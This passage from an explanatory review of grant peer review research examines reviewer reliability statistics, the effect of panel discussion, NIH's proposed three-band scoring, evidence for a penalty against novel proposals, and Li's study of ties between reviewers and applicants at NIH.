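The panels also differed greatly in consistency. In the least consistent panel, only one proposal was funded in every draw, and another ranged from fifth place to last. In the most consistent, every member gave the same score to a group of six proposals, all of which were funded in every draw. The six may have been obviously excellent, or members may have agreed on the scores during discussion, before anyone voted.

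### Simulated NIH panels that could not agree

The most discouraging result comes from a simulation of NIH review in which 43 reviewers scored 25 real applications. Pier and colleagues (2018) analyzed 83 individual ratings and estimated the intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between reviewers scoring the same proposal, at zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14). Their 2017 analysis used a different statistic and gave 0.08.

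NIH had funded all 25 applications, some at the first attempt and others after a revision, and they came from roughly the top 18% of what NIH receives. Such a narrow range of quality lowers the ICC even if the reviewers are competent, so the result is weaker evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary than some critics have suggested.

NIH data on the full range of applications show much higher agreement among reviewers. In a random sample of 2,076 R01 applications from 2014 to 2016, the preliminary score of a single reviewer had an ICC of 0.34, and the average of three reviewers had an ICC of 0.61. When only the best-scored two-thirds of the sample are included, the single-reviewer estimate drops to exactly zero. On this view, Pier's estimate of zero is to be expected from a set of strong applications, even when reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones across the whole pool.

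The objection is sound, but the comparison exaggerates it. The two-thirds of applications were chosen using the same scores that were then used to calculate the ICC. Choosing applications with similar average scores makes the differences between those averages small, while the disagreement around each average remains. Pier's applications were chosen by earlier reviewers, whose errors were unrelated to those of the new reviewers. An application that was included because of a lucky first review should still look weaker to a new reviewer, so there are still differences in quality for the new reviewers to agree on.

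A rough calculation shows how much. If the total variance of a single reviewer's scores is 1, an ICC of 0.34 means that 0.34 comes from differences between applications and 0.66 from disagreement between reviewers. If the first reviewers' average had a reliability of 0.61 and NIH kept the top 18%, then, assuming a bell curve, the variance in underlying quality among the remaining applications would fall by about half, from 0.34 to 0.18. The ICC for a new reviewer would be 0.18/(0.18 + 0.66), or about 0.21. If the first review had been perfect, the variance would have fallen to 0.07 and the ICC would be about 0.10.

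So range restriction alone should have reduced the ICC to between 0.10 and 0.21. Pier's interval, which ends at 0.14, covers only the lower part of this range. The choice of applications probably explains most of the gap between 0.34 and zero, but the mock reviewers may also have agreed somewhat less than NIH's usual reviewers do. With 25 applications, it's hard to be sure.

Even when the estimate is exactly zero, the true value may be small but positive. The usual method estimates how much the applications' average scores differ beyond what noise would produce. When they differ by less than noise would produce, as can easily happen with two or three reviewers per application, the method returns zero because a variance can't be negative.

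### One reviewer or several

Reliability studies can seem to contradict each other when one reports the ICC for a single reviewer's scores and another reports it for an average of several reviewers' scores. In Norway, Hesselberg and colleagues found ICCs of 0.18 to 0.29 for single reviewers and 0.50 to 0.65 for averages. The single-reviewer range is the one to compare with Pier's ICC of zero, which is also for a single reviewer.

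The Spearman–Brown formula converts one kind of figure into the other. Suppose each score is the sum of the proposal's underlying quality, which varies between proposals with variance *Q*, and an independent error with variance *E*. The reliability of a single reviewer, *r*, is the share due to quality:

*r* = *Q* / (*Q* + *E*)

Averaging *n* reviewers leaves *Q* alone and divides *E* by *n*, so the reliability of the average, *R*, is:

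*R* = *Q* / (*Q* + *E*/*n*) = *nQ* / (*nQ* + *E*)

To get rid of *Q* and *E*, divide the top and bottom by *Q* + *E*. Since *Q*/(*Q* + *E*) is *r* and *E*/(*Q* + *E*) is 1 − *r*, this gives:

*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The single-reviewer ICC was 0.26 at both the Kavli Trust and the Austrian Science Fund. At that value, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.78/1.52, or about 0.51. Eight give 0.74 and nine give 0.76, so a funder would need nine to reach 0.75. Solving the formula for *n* gives *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*)), which is 8.5 here and rounds up to nine. Each additional reviewer raises reliability by less than the one before, and reaching 0.90 would take 26.

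The table applies the formula to the single-reviewer figures.

| Reviews | ICC of one reviewer | ICC of three averaged | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated NIH panels, funded applications only (2017 estimate) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 35 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 0.40 | 14 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.23 | 0.47 | 11 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 0.51 | 9 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.55 | 8 |
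| NIH, full range of R01 applications | 0.34 | 0.61 | 6 |

In the old NSF experiment, the correlation between two independent averages of four reviewers' scores was 0.60–0.66. This correlation is an estimate of *R*, and solving the formula for the single-reviewer ICC gives about 0.27 to 0.33. Reviewers at the NSF in the 1970s, NIH in the 2010s and several Norwegian funders therefore seem about equally reliable when they score a full range of proposals, with ICCs mostly between 0.2 and 0.35.

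NIH's reliability of 0.61 falls short of the 0.75 cutoff for "good" but meets another common standard for it. The psychologist Domenic Cicchetti's rule of thumb rates reliability from 0.60 to 0.74 as good and 0.75 or more as excellent.

If there is money for 13% of proposals, the same bell-curve calculation as before implies that two panels whose average scores had a reliability of 0.5 would agree on about 36% of their winners. At a reliability of 0.75, they would agree on about 54%. Going from three reviewers to nine would raise reliability that much but roughly triple the cost of reviewing, and nearly half the winners would still depend on which nine people read the proposals.

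But tripling that cost may still be reasonable, because applicants bear most of the cost of a competition. Graves and colleagues surveyed researchers behind 54 of the Australian proposals and found that preparing each one took a median of 22 working days. They estimated that the 2009 round cost 47.9 million Australian dollars, with applicants bearing 85% and peer review accounting for 9%. They recommended panels of 11, the largest size they tested. Compared with smaller panels, these cost about 18,500 Australian dollars, or 3% of the average grant, for each additional reliable decision. The survey covered only two institutes in Brisbane, so the exact costs are uncertain, but reviewers would have to cost many times more before applicants no longer bore most of the total.

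### What panel discussion changes

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that reviewers make their errors independently, which is roughly true when people write reviews at home but not when a panel talks for ten minutes and then votes.

If 20 members of an NIH study section voted independently and each had an ICC of 0.34, their average score would have a high reliability of 0.91. But most members haven't studied the proposal closely, and they tend to follow the assigned reviewers, who seldom move far from their first scores. If the other 17 members simply copy the three who wrote critiques, the 20 votes contain no more information than three, and the reliability stays near 0.61.

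Discussion could still help if it brought out something the individual readers had missed, such as a statistical flaw or an earlier experiment that had already answered the question. Two panels that discussed the same proposal should then agree more with each other, because both would have learned more about it. In the mock panels run by Pier and colleagues (2017), members of the same panel agreed more after discussion, but different panels didn't move closer to each other.

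Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), in *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals*, got a similar result with real proposals. Two panels reviewed the same 65 proposals, and their scores after discussion agreed no better than the simple averages of their reviewers' scores before discussion. The two studies used different kinds of panel and different sets of proposals, so the result is less likely to be specific to either study.

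Hesselberg and colleagues' explanation is that people defer to a senior colleague, anchor on the first number they hear, or go along with the group. This narrows the spread of scores without making them more accurate, and it makes a panel's agreement hard to interpret. If 12 members vote within a point of each other, a funder may think it has 12 independent opinions when the scores reflect the views of one or two persuasive members.

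Meetings may still be useful, because discussion might produce better feedback for applicants and might catch a rare but disastrous mistake without changing the average agreement. But a funder that wants to know how reliable its scores are has to record them before the discussion starts. Two more independent reviews seem more likely to improve reliability than a longer meeting.

### Where the disagreement comes from

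Correcting for how strict or lenient reviewers are would hardly reduce disagreement in the Norwegian data. Hesselberg and colleagues measured how far each score lay from the application's mean and then split the variation in these gaps by source. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation, while differences between applications accounted for 24.1%, because some proposals divide almost everyone who reads them. Another 55.2% was unexplained and mostly reflects how particular reviewers reacted to particular proposals. When the researchers adjusted all scores for each reviewer's strictness, the average disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. The Swiss ranking model makes a similar correction for voters' habits, which would probably make little difference in Norway.

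These percentages are shares of the variation in the size of the disagreements, whereas the ICC is a share of the variation in the scores themselves. The 24.1% means that some applications are consistently more divisive than others, not that the quality of the applications explains 24.1% of the scores.

The researchers registered 15 predictions before the analysis, and only four held up. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, though the researchers had expected them to disagree less. The funders matched reviewers to applications, so the experts may have received harder cases. Reviewers with a duty to study the application in depth disagreed about 6% less than those without that duty, and panels whose members were all of one gender disagreed about 2% less than evenly mixed ones. None of these differences would change a typical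 decision, but with nearly 90,000 reviews in the analysis, even tiny effects are statistically significant.

Still, the result for experts suggests that some disagreement reflects knowledge. Someone who knows a method well can see problems that an outsider would miss, and two such people can reasonably differ over how serious the problems are. Harnad argues that some disagreement is essential to science. Reducing it might even make peer review less valid. Program officers sometimes deliberately choose reviewers with different backgrounds. For example, a clinician may judge whether a trial matters to patients while a statistician judges whether it can work, and having both is useful because their scores can differ.

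Averaging the scores hides disagreement that the funder needs to know about. On NIH's scale, where lower is better, suppose the clinician gives a trial a 2 because the question is important and the statistician gives it an 8 because the sample is far too small. The mean is 5, the same as for a mediocre trial that both reviewers scored 5. But the first trial could be excellent with more patients, while the second will probably stay mediocre.

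Disagreement is therefore useful to the extent that someone reads the reviewers' reasons and acts on them. NSF officers told researchers in the 1970s that they did this. But average ratings alone accounted for 92% of the variation in funding decisions in NSF's mail-reviewed chemical dynamics program and 70% in its solid-state physics program, according to figures Harnad takes from the original reports. The comments might have mattered in close cases, or they might mostly have repeated the judgments behind the ratings.

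Hesselberg and colleagues accept that reviewers can disagree for good reasons but think there has to be a limit to how much they disagree. If another equally sensible set of reviewers would have reversed the decision, the applicant's result depends on who read the proposal, however thoughtful each review was. This argument seems right for a funder that allocates money by average scores. They suggest clearer criteria, example proposals for each grade and more independent reviews, though they expect only modest gains. They also cite a systematic review of reviewer training, which found only ten controlled trials across grants and journals and no clear evidence that any method worked.

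### NIH's proposal to report three bands

In August 2026, NIH proposed to stop reporting final scores, partly because of their limited precision. Study sections would still score discussed applications as they do now, but NIH would use the final scores only to sort applications into "most competitive" (the top 25%), "competitive" (the next 25%) and "not discussed". Applicants, program staff, the leaders of NIH's institutes and the advisory councils that review funding plans would no longer see the final scores. They would all still get the written critiques and the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria.

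A working group of NIH leaders recommended the change after looking at research on whether scores predict results and at NIH's own review data. NIH argues that the change would encourage staff to read the critiques and weigh an application against the rest of the institute's research. It also says the change would match practice at NSF and the US Departments of Energy and Agriculture.

Scientific societies opposed the proposal. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS 2026) urged NIH to keep reporting the scores. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) conceded that scores may not separate two closely ranked applications but said they can still distinguish one near the top from one near the bottom. It also warned that without the scores, Congress and the public would find it harder to tell when officials had overruled the reviewers. NIH has promised to publish an analysis of the comments,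 and its notice doesn't commit the agency to any change.

DrugMonkey suspects that NIH may in effect have started choosing this way already. In fiscal year 2025, the percentile at which an application was almost certain to be funded fell to about 4, from about 9 in earlier years, and many applications with single-digit percentiles went unfunded. A larger role for staff judgment could explain this, but so could a shortage of money, and DrugMonkey attributes the overall drop in success rates mainly to NIH paying for several years of a grant at once.

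NIH is right that its scores look more exact than they are. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, estimating the average to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence takes about 384 independent reviewers. On this evidence, ranking an application that scored 13 above one that scored 14 is close to random. Graves and colleagues cite an estimate of 38,416 reviews per NIH application, which the same formula gives for a margin of 0.01 points.

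Some evidence suggests that repeated reviews agree more on broad categories than on rankings. Graves and colleagues also cite a comparison of two similar review processes on 248 proposals. Agreement on the rankings was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but it was 0.44 on whether a proposal was clearly fundable.

But placement in bands would also be unreliable near the cutoffs. With a reliability of 0.61, only about 54% of the applications in the top quarter would be placed there again by new reviewers. An application just below the cutoff for the top quarter would get a worse label than one just above it, and decision-makers would not know how close the two had been.

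The bands would also discard meaningful differences between applications. An application at the 1st percentile and one at the 24th would both be "most competitive", although Li and Agha found that scores predicted later citations best at the very top of the range. If NIH funds 13% of applications and takes nearly all of them from the top band, about half the band will go unfunded, and staff will have to choose without knowing which applications the panel rated highest.

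A funder could disclose the uncertainty in its scores without hiding the scores themselves. It could publish each score with a margin of error, or tell applicants how often their proposal would have won if the panel's votes had been resampled, as Graves and colleagues suggest. NIH would instead let program staff choose among the applications within each band. Staff may know things that the panel doesn't, but none of these experiments tested whether two program officers given the same critiques would choose the same applications.

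## Evidence on how panels treat novel proposals

Evidence on whether reviewers penalize novel proposals is mixed. Scientists have long suspected that they do, and adding reviewers can't correct a bias that all of them share. A review by Guthrie and colleagues named bias against innovative work as the best-documented effect of grant peer review. The most careful experiment found that proposals received lower scores for departing from existing work, but the size of this novelty penalty depends heavily on how the researchers analyzed the data. In a study of more than 100,000 funding periods of NIH grants, the more novel grants were renewed more often.

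### A field experiment at a medical school

Researchers can't measure a novelty penalty directly because they can't observe how a proposal would have scored if it had been less novel but equally good. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, got closer than most to measuring it by redesigning part of a real grant competition at a US medical school.

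The school asked for research ideas about a disease of the hormone system. It received 150 single-author proposals, averaging about six pages. The best 12 won $2,500 each and helped set the topics for a second round worth $1 million. The researchers recruited 142 faculty members as reviewers, who had an average of 101 publications each. About a third had published on the disease, about a third had not but had coauthored with someone who had, and about a third had neither connection.

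Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for impact, from 1 to 10. This produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. Reviewers worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. Random assignment separates the effect of a reviewer's expertise from the kind of proposal that experts receive. The two are usually hard to separate because funders tend to match reviewers to proposals.

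To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian label each proposal with keywords from the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. They then calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles. A proposal with four keywords has six pairs, so if only one pair is new, the proposal's novelty is 1/6, or 17%. The average proposal had about 12 keywords, which make 66 pairs. This measure counts any unusual combination as novel, even an absurd one, and can miss a new idea whose keywords have appeared together before.

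Intellectual distance is how far a proposal's subject lies from a reviewer's own expertise. Boudreau and colleagues measured it by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's past papers. Unlike a proposal's novelty, its distance differs from one reviewer to the next.

### The size of the novelty penalty

An earlier working paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), reported that a proposal one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower, or about seven places out of 150. Its score was 0.24 points lower on the ten-point scale. If a funder funds 13% of proposals and scores follow a bell curve, a drop of this size would cut a typical proposal's chance of funding from 13% to about 10%.

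The published version doesn't include the 4.5-point figure. Its main estimate uses 689 reviews of proposals from inside the university, because the researchers had publication records only for those applicants. After adjusting for the applicant's record, the topic, the proposal's length and other features, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. Without adjustment, the drop was 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

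The penalty per standard deviation of novelty is roughly 0.77 points in the published version with the adjustments and 0.07 without them, compared with 0.24 in the working paper.

Boudreau and colleagues think the adjustments uncover a penalty that other differences between proposals had hidden, and they point out that adding controls generally made the estimate more negative. They may be right, but the 689 reviews cover only about 50 proposals, at about 14 reviews each. A model that adjusts so few proposals for so many features can give unstable estimates, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

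The penalty also fell almost entirely on the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, scores rose with novelty, so reviewers seem to have liked moderately new ideas but been wary of very unusual ones.

Ordinary competitions might be harsher on novel proposals, because this call encouraged unconventional ideas and its short format didn't require preliminary data. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) report that some scientists attribute NIH's caution to its emphasis on preliminary findings, which a researcher with a really new idea may not have.

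### Lower scores from specialists

The evidence on intellectual distance is stronger, because chance decided which reviewers read which proposals. Reviewers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. When the researchers compared scores for the same proposal and allowed for each reviewer's general strictness, the most distant reviewers gave about 0.86 points more than the closest. (Haining Wang, in the study of golden tickets, cites this experiment as showing that reviewers mark down distant work, which is the reverse of what it found.)

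A proposal can score lower just because its reviewers know the subject well. At NIH, where reviewers know the applicants' names, familiarity can also help an applicant.

Boudreau and colleagues think specialists give lower scores because they notice more faults. Scores did not drop sharply for the proposals closest to specialists' own work, or for those that were both close and novel, as would be expected if specialists were marking down their competitors. Instead, scores changed smoothly with distance, nearly all reviewers showed the same tendency, and neither seniority nor gender made a detectable difference. Distant reviewers weren't simply guessing, because guessing would have spread their scores more widely, and the spread didn't change.

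Nobody followed the projects to see how they turned out, so the specialists may have been right about the faults or given too much weight to small ones. Boudreau and colleagues lean toward trusting the specialists. They found that ranking proposals by the closest specialist's score, instead of the average of all the reviewers' scores, would move each proposal by 31.8 places on average, which they call "staggering". Most of that movement could be noise. Differences between proposals accounted for about 26% of the variation in scores. With that much disagreement, and assuming scores follow a bell curve, replacing the average of 14 reviews with any single review would move proposals by about 32 places.

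### Explanations for the novelty penalty

In the working paper, the most published reviewers were harsher on novel proposals than other reviewers were, but slightly less harsh when the topic was close to their own. Reviewers closest to the topic were not the hardest on novelty, as they should have been if established researchers were marking down ideas that might threaten their own work. Boudreau and colleagues took this to suggest that unfamiliar ideas are hard to judge, and that expertise on the topic helps a little.

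Novel proposals might also have been worse. When the researchers controlled for 27 measures of the applicants' publication records, the estimated penalty hardly changed, which makes it less likely that weaker scientists wrote the novel proposals. This test can't rule out that good scientists' most novel ideas are often their worst, and the researchers acknowledge in the published version that novelty may go with lower average results.

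Another common explanation is that reviewers worry too much about whether a project can work. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), for example, attributes the bias partly to an "undue fixation on feasibility". The medical school's reviewers had rated feasibility separately, and when the researchers controlled for those ratings, the novelty penalty shrank by 23%.

That figure could overstate the importance of feasibility, because a reviewer who dislikes an idea may also call it infeasible to justify a low score. It could also understate feasibility's importance, because a single rating from 1 to 10 captures a reviewer's practical doubts only roughly. The published version omits this test.

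### How criticism spreads between reviewers

Members of most panels see each other's scores, unlike the medical school's reviewers. Lane and colleagues studied the effect of this in *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), a field experiment on the evaluation of novel projects. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), the experiment suggests that reviewers lower their scores after seeing lower ones by more than they raise them after seeing higher ones.

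One plausible reason is that a single flaw can make a project fail, while a colleague's praise seldom tells a reviewer who already likes the proposal anything new. Reviewers may also fear blame for funding a failure more than for rejecting a project that would have succeeded, since few people would learn of the second mistake.

Suppose one proposal gets 6, 6, 6 and 6 on a scale where higher is better, and another gets 9, 9, 3 and 3, so both average 6. The reviewers then see each other's scores. The first proposal's scores stay the same, but the second's supporters each lower their scores by two points and its critics each raise theirs by one. The second proposal now has 7, 7, 4 and 4, and its average has dropped to 5.5 only because its reviewers disagreed.

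This would especially hurt novel proposals if reviewers disagreed more about them than about other proposals. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, assume that reviewers do, and argue that funders who average scores therefore tend to pass over novel ideas. The data don't support the assumption very well. At the medical school, scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for conventional ones. Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) studied reviews at 49 journals, and Haining Wang reports that the reviewers disagreed about equally at every level of novelty. But journal reviewers, unlike grant reviewers, read finished papers and already know whether the experiment worked.

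Risk may predict disagreement among reviewers better than novelty does. Wang also cites an experiment in which 605 experienced reviewers read mock review statements, and scores varied more for the riskier statements. An abstract from the Peer Review Congress also concludes that risk dominated reviewers' judgments and was an important source of disagreement. Neither experiment used real proposals. If the finding holds on real panels, the asymmetry that Lane and colleagues found would mostly hurt projects that look risky, whether or not they are novel.

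### Risk and novelty in NIH renewals

Novelty and risk are easy to confuse. In the 1980s, Marshall and Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The idea contradicted decades of medical opinion but was fairly simple to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. Other projects are risky but not especially new, such as another attempt at a problem that several laboratories have failed to solve.

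Azoulay and Greenblatt studied 103,164 funding periods of NIH research grants from 1980 to 2015. They had no access to rejected first applications, so they looked at which grants NIH renewed. It renewed 45.2% overall. They used four signs of risk, based on the papers each grant had already produced, to compare the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth.

| Sign of risk | How the researchers measured it | Drop in renewal rate (percentage points) |
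| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme outcomes | Gap in citation percentile between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the work without also citing its sources | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs new to the researcher in the past five years | 6.9 |
| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs that no comparable NIH grantee was using | 4.0 |

Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted their comparisons for the researcher's age, citations and past funding, among other things. Some of the gaps shrank when they also adjusted for the number and quality of the papers, but the pattern remained. They describe the results as correlations and don't claim that risk caused the lower renewal rates.

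The measures depend on how the work turned out. A grant with one famous paper and one that nobody cited counts as risky, but the panel may have been reacting to the disappointing paper. Some researchers may also never have applied for renewal. Someone who had moved to a new topic might have preferred to apply for a new grant, and the missing renewal would look like a penalty for pivoting. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that most researchers do apply, because their laboratories depend on the money. They also found that pivoting carried a similar penalty whether or not the original proposal had announced the change, so panels weren't simply punishing people who had abandoned their plans.

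Grants were renewed more often when their papers were more novel, meaning that they used more keyword pairs that were new to the whole literature in the previous three years. This advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. The result is the best evidence against a general bias toward familiar work.

Azoulay and Greenblatt's finding may not contradict the medical school experiment. Boudreau and colleagues counted combinations that nobody had published, while Azoulay and Greenblatt counted recent combinations, including fashionable ones. A laboratory that took up the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2014 would probably have counted as novel even though much of its field was doing the same. Renewal panels can also see that a new idea has already produced papers, while the medical school's reviewers had only the idea.

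### Applicants to the European Research Council

The European Commission set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund "high-risk/high-gain" research, so its panels should be unusually open to novelty. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) tested this using applicants' earlier papers. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that authors don't usually cite together.

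Applicants with a history of novel work were less likely to win a grant than those without one, and the gap was largest for early-career applicants. Applicants who had published high-impact papers also showed the gap, so a lack of past success doesn't explain it. Veugelers sat on the ERC's Scientific Council from 2013 to 2018, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as an outsider's complaint.

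A reply from the ERC's side in Science|Business pointed out that the study covers 2007 to 2013 and infers what people proposed from what they had published. That inference is a weakness because an applicant with an eccentric record may send the ERC a safe proposal, and a conventional scientist may save a bold idea for it. The result shows how the ERC's panels treated certain kinds of researchers, but is only indirect evidence of how they treated novel proposals.

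The journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), replaced "risky" with "novel" in its title. It also found that early-career winners later produced more highly novel research than unsuccessful applicants, partly because the unsuccessful ones cut back on it. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that rejected applicants had learned that novelty isn't rewarded.

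Applicants may already tailor their proposals to what they expect panels to like. In a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a program that gave out money quickly, 78% said they would change their research substantially if funders' demands didn't constrain them, according to Azoulay and Greenblatt. Studies of review scores cover only submitted proposals, so they can't measure the effect of scientists holding back other ideas.

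### When a lower score is a mistake

Even a well-measured novelty penalty doesn't prove that panels are biased, because risk aversion, misjudgment and accurate assessment can all produce the same low score. Suppose a conventional project will certainly produce 10 units of scientific value, and a novel one has a 10% chance of producing 150 and otherwise produces nothing. The novel project is worth 15 on average. A reviewer who knows the odds but prefers a certain 10 is risk-averse. A reviewer who thinks the chance is only 2% has misjudged the project, and reviewers who routinely underestimate novel projects in this way are biased. But if the true chance is 5%, the novel project is worth 7.5 on average and deserves the lower score.

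Risk aversion makes little sense for a large funder. If it funds 100 of these novel projects, each with a 10% chance of success, and their successes are independent, it has nearly a 90% chance of getting more value than it would from 100 conventional projects. A foundation that funds only five would have a 59% chance of getting nothing. It might reasonably accept that risk, but it and its donors would need to be patient.

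To show that the penalty for novelty is a mistake, researchers would have to find that novel projects do better than conventional ones with the same score when failures are counted. If the two groups do equally well, the scores were accurate. Boudreau and colleagues didn't track results, and the ERC comparison covers only who won grants, so neither study shows whether the penalty is a mistake.

In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan make the best-known argument that novel work is worth more. They argue that novel research is more likely to have a major impact but also more likely to fail, and that other scientists take longer to recognize it. If so, a panel that rejected novel proposals could appear to have chosen well after three years but poorly after fifteen. Their evidence supports part of the claim that novel work is worth more, but it comes from published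 papers and leaves out projects that never produced one. Novel papers could therefore do very well even if the average novel project did not.

Novel proposals may in fact be less successful on average. The 2012 working paper cites a study of patents by Fleming (2001), in which unusual combinations of technologies were less successful on average but produced a disproportionate share of breakthroughs. If grants work the same way, reviewers who give novel proposals lower scores may be predicting their average success correctly. A funder that wants breakthroughs would still be wrong to rank proposals by that average.

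Azoulay and Greenblatt offer more direct evidence that NIH's penalty for risk is too large. If panels hold risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants that pass should do better than the safe ones. Among renewed grants, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often, but the result on the extreme-outcomes measure reversed after they adjusted for the earlier grant's productivity. The comparison also uses averages, but the grants that matter most for this question are those that barely passed. A few very successful projects could raise the average for risky grants even if those near the cutoff were no better than safe ones.

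They also found that the penalty was generally larger for new investigators and, for some kinds of risk, in more novel areas. They argue that this pattern should be reversed, because a funder learns the most by exploring where it knows the least. The argument is good for fields but weaker for new investigators, since a panel with no track record to consult may reasonably put more weight on the latest results.

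Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's *Incentives and creativity* (2011) compared NIH grantees with similar scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and supports people for longer. The study suggests that researchers do bolder work when they won't lose their laboratory over a failed project. A funder could act on that finding without changing how it scores proposals. Haining Wang calls the study the clearest evidence that a funding rule can increase exceptional work, but as Azoulay and Greenblatt note, it doesn't show that NIH panels punish risk.

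Azoulay (2023) proposed that NIH use its records, which include rejected applications, to check whether the penalty for risk also applies to first awards. That would show whether panels penalize risky proposals at that stage, but not whether the penalty is justified. A funder could test this by choosing at random among novel and conventional proposals with similar scores and following the funded projects for a decade or more. New Zealand already uses a lottery to fund unconventional health research, though on a small scale.

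## Studies of ties between reviewers and applicants

Reviewers in the medical school experiment didn't know whose proposals they were scoring, but most grant reviewers do. In a specialized field, they have often met the applicant or used the applicant's results. They may know that the laboratory's data can be trusted, but they may also want to see a friend or a favorite line of research funded. Either would help a good applicant, so the success rate of connected applicants isn't enough to determine whether reviewers are well informed or biased.

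### Separating favoritism from information

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, separated reviewers' expertise from their bias at NIH by examining how much a tie between reviewer and applicant helps proposals of different quality. The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Tie between reviewer and applicant | Weak proposals funded | Strong proposals funded |
| --- | --- | --- |
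| None | 10% | 30% |
| Tie brings only favoritism | 15% | 35% |
| Tie brings only better information | 5% | 35% |
| Tie brings both | 10% | 40% |

Favoritism raises the funding rates of strong and weak applicants equally. Better information raises the rate for strong applicants and lowers it for weak ones, because a reviewer who knows the work is better at recognizing both. When a tie brings both favoritism and better information, the two effects cancel out for weak applicants, who do no better than they would without the tie.

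Li's model also explains why a committee might listen to a reviewer it knows is biased. Suppose proposals are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 10, and only those above 6 are worth the money. A reviewer who judges quality perfectly but adds a point for work in their own area will recommend everything above 5. Those proposals average 7.5, so the committee should follow the advice, although it will fund some between 5 and 6. A reviewer who adds five points will recommend everything above 1, and those proposals average 5.5. The committee should then ignore the advice, which means losing the reviewer's knowledge of the proposals' quality.

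### NIH reviewers who had cited the applicant

An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), describes the method in detail and covers 93,558 R01 applications from 1992 to 2005. Li counted a reviewer as tied to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH's rules already kept coauthors, advisors and colleagues out of the discussion and the vote, so these ties mostly reflect knowledge of the applicant's work, and the reviewer may never have met the applicant.

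Good scientists get cited more, so simply comparing applicants whom reviewers had cited with those they hadn't would mistake quality for favoritism. Li avoided this problem by using the difference between permanent and temporary study section members. Permanent members serve four-year terms, read eight to ten applications per meeting and attend every discussion. Temporary members usually read one or two applications and often miss the discussions of the others. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. For example, among applicants cited by exactly one reviewer, those cited by a permanent member have a more influential supporter but shouldn't be better scientists than those cited by a temporary member. The two groups had almost identical publication records.

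Li also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. R01 applicants usually present nearly finished work as preliminary results, and they often publish it even if NIH turns them down. Li therefore counted citations to papers that the applicant published on the proposal's topic within a year of the review, too early for the grant to have funded them. As a check, she compared applications that received the same score at the same meeting, but only some of which were funded because NIH's institutes had different budgets. The funded ones did no better on this measure, so the grant doesn't seem to have affected it.

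Li found that each additional tie to a permanent member was associated with a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of funding, compared with an average chance of 21.4%. The gap fell to 1.5 points when she adjusted for the applicant's record and to 0.7 when she also held the total number of ties constant. Most of the raw advantage therefore came from connected applicants being better scientists. In the published version, which counts scores that beat the funding line instead of actual awards, the effect is 0.5 points.

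Li attributes about 0.5 of the draft's 0.7 percentage points to favoritism. That favoritism raises an applicant's chance of funding as much as improving the proposal by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees also judged applicants with a tie to a permanent member more accurately. Each additional 100 citations went with a 1.09-point higher chance of funding for these applicants, about 60% more than the 0.67 points for applicants without such a tie. Li found both effects again when she compared the same applicant at meetings with different numbers of tied reviewers.

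The evidence that ties improve judgment has a weakness, because the published version matches papers to proposals more strictly and leaves 86% of applications with no matched citations. An extra permanent tie added 1.3 points for applications with matched citations and 0.4 points for those without, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Li's result is much clearer when she ranks applications by how far their citations exceeded what the applicant's record predicted. The top quarter gained nearly two points from a tie and the bottom quarter gained nothing. However, at least 45% of the top quarter also had no matched citations, and ranked high only because their applicants' records predicted so few. Li's finding that ties improve judgment is plausible and held up when she varied the matching rules, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

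Li's results were also too noisy to show whether ties help reviewers judge people applying for their first major grant. Li suggests that a reviewer who has cited a newcomer's paper may know the senior scientist who ran the laboratory rather than the newcomer.

### The cost of ignoring ties

To weigh the two effects against each other, Li simulated which applications would have won if committees had treated applicants with ties to permanent members as if they had none. In the simulation, about 2,500 applications changed status, and the funded projects as a group produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the decline in the published paper at about 3%.

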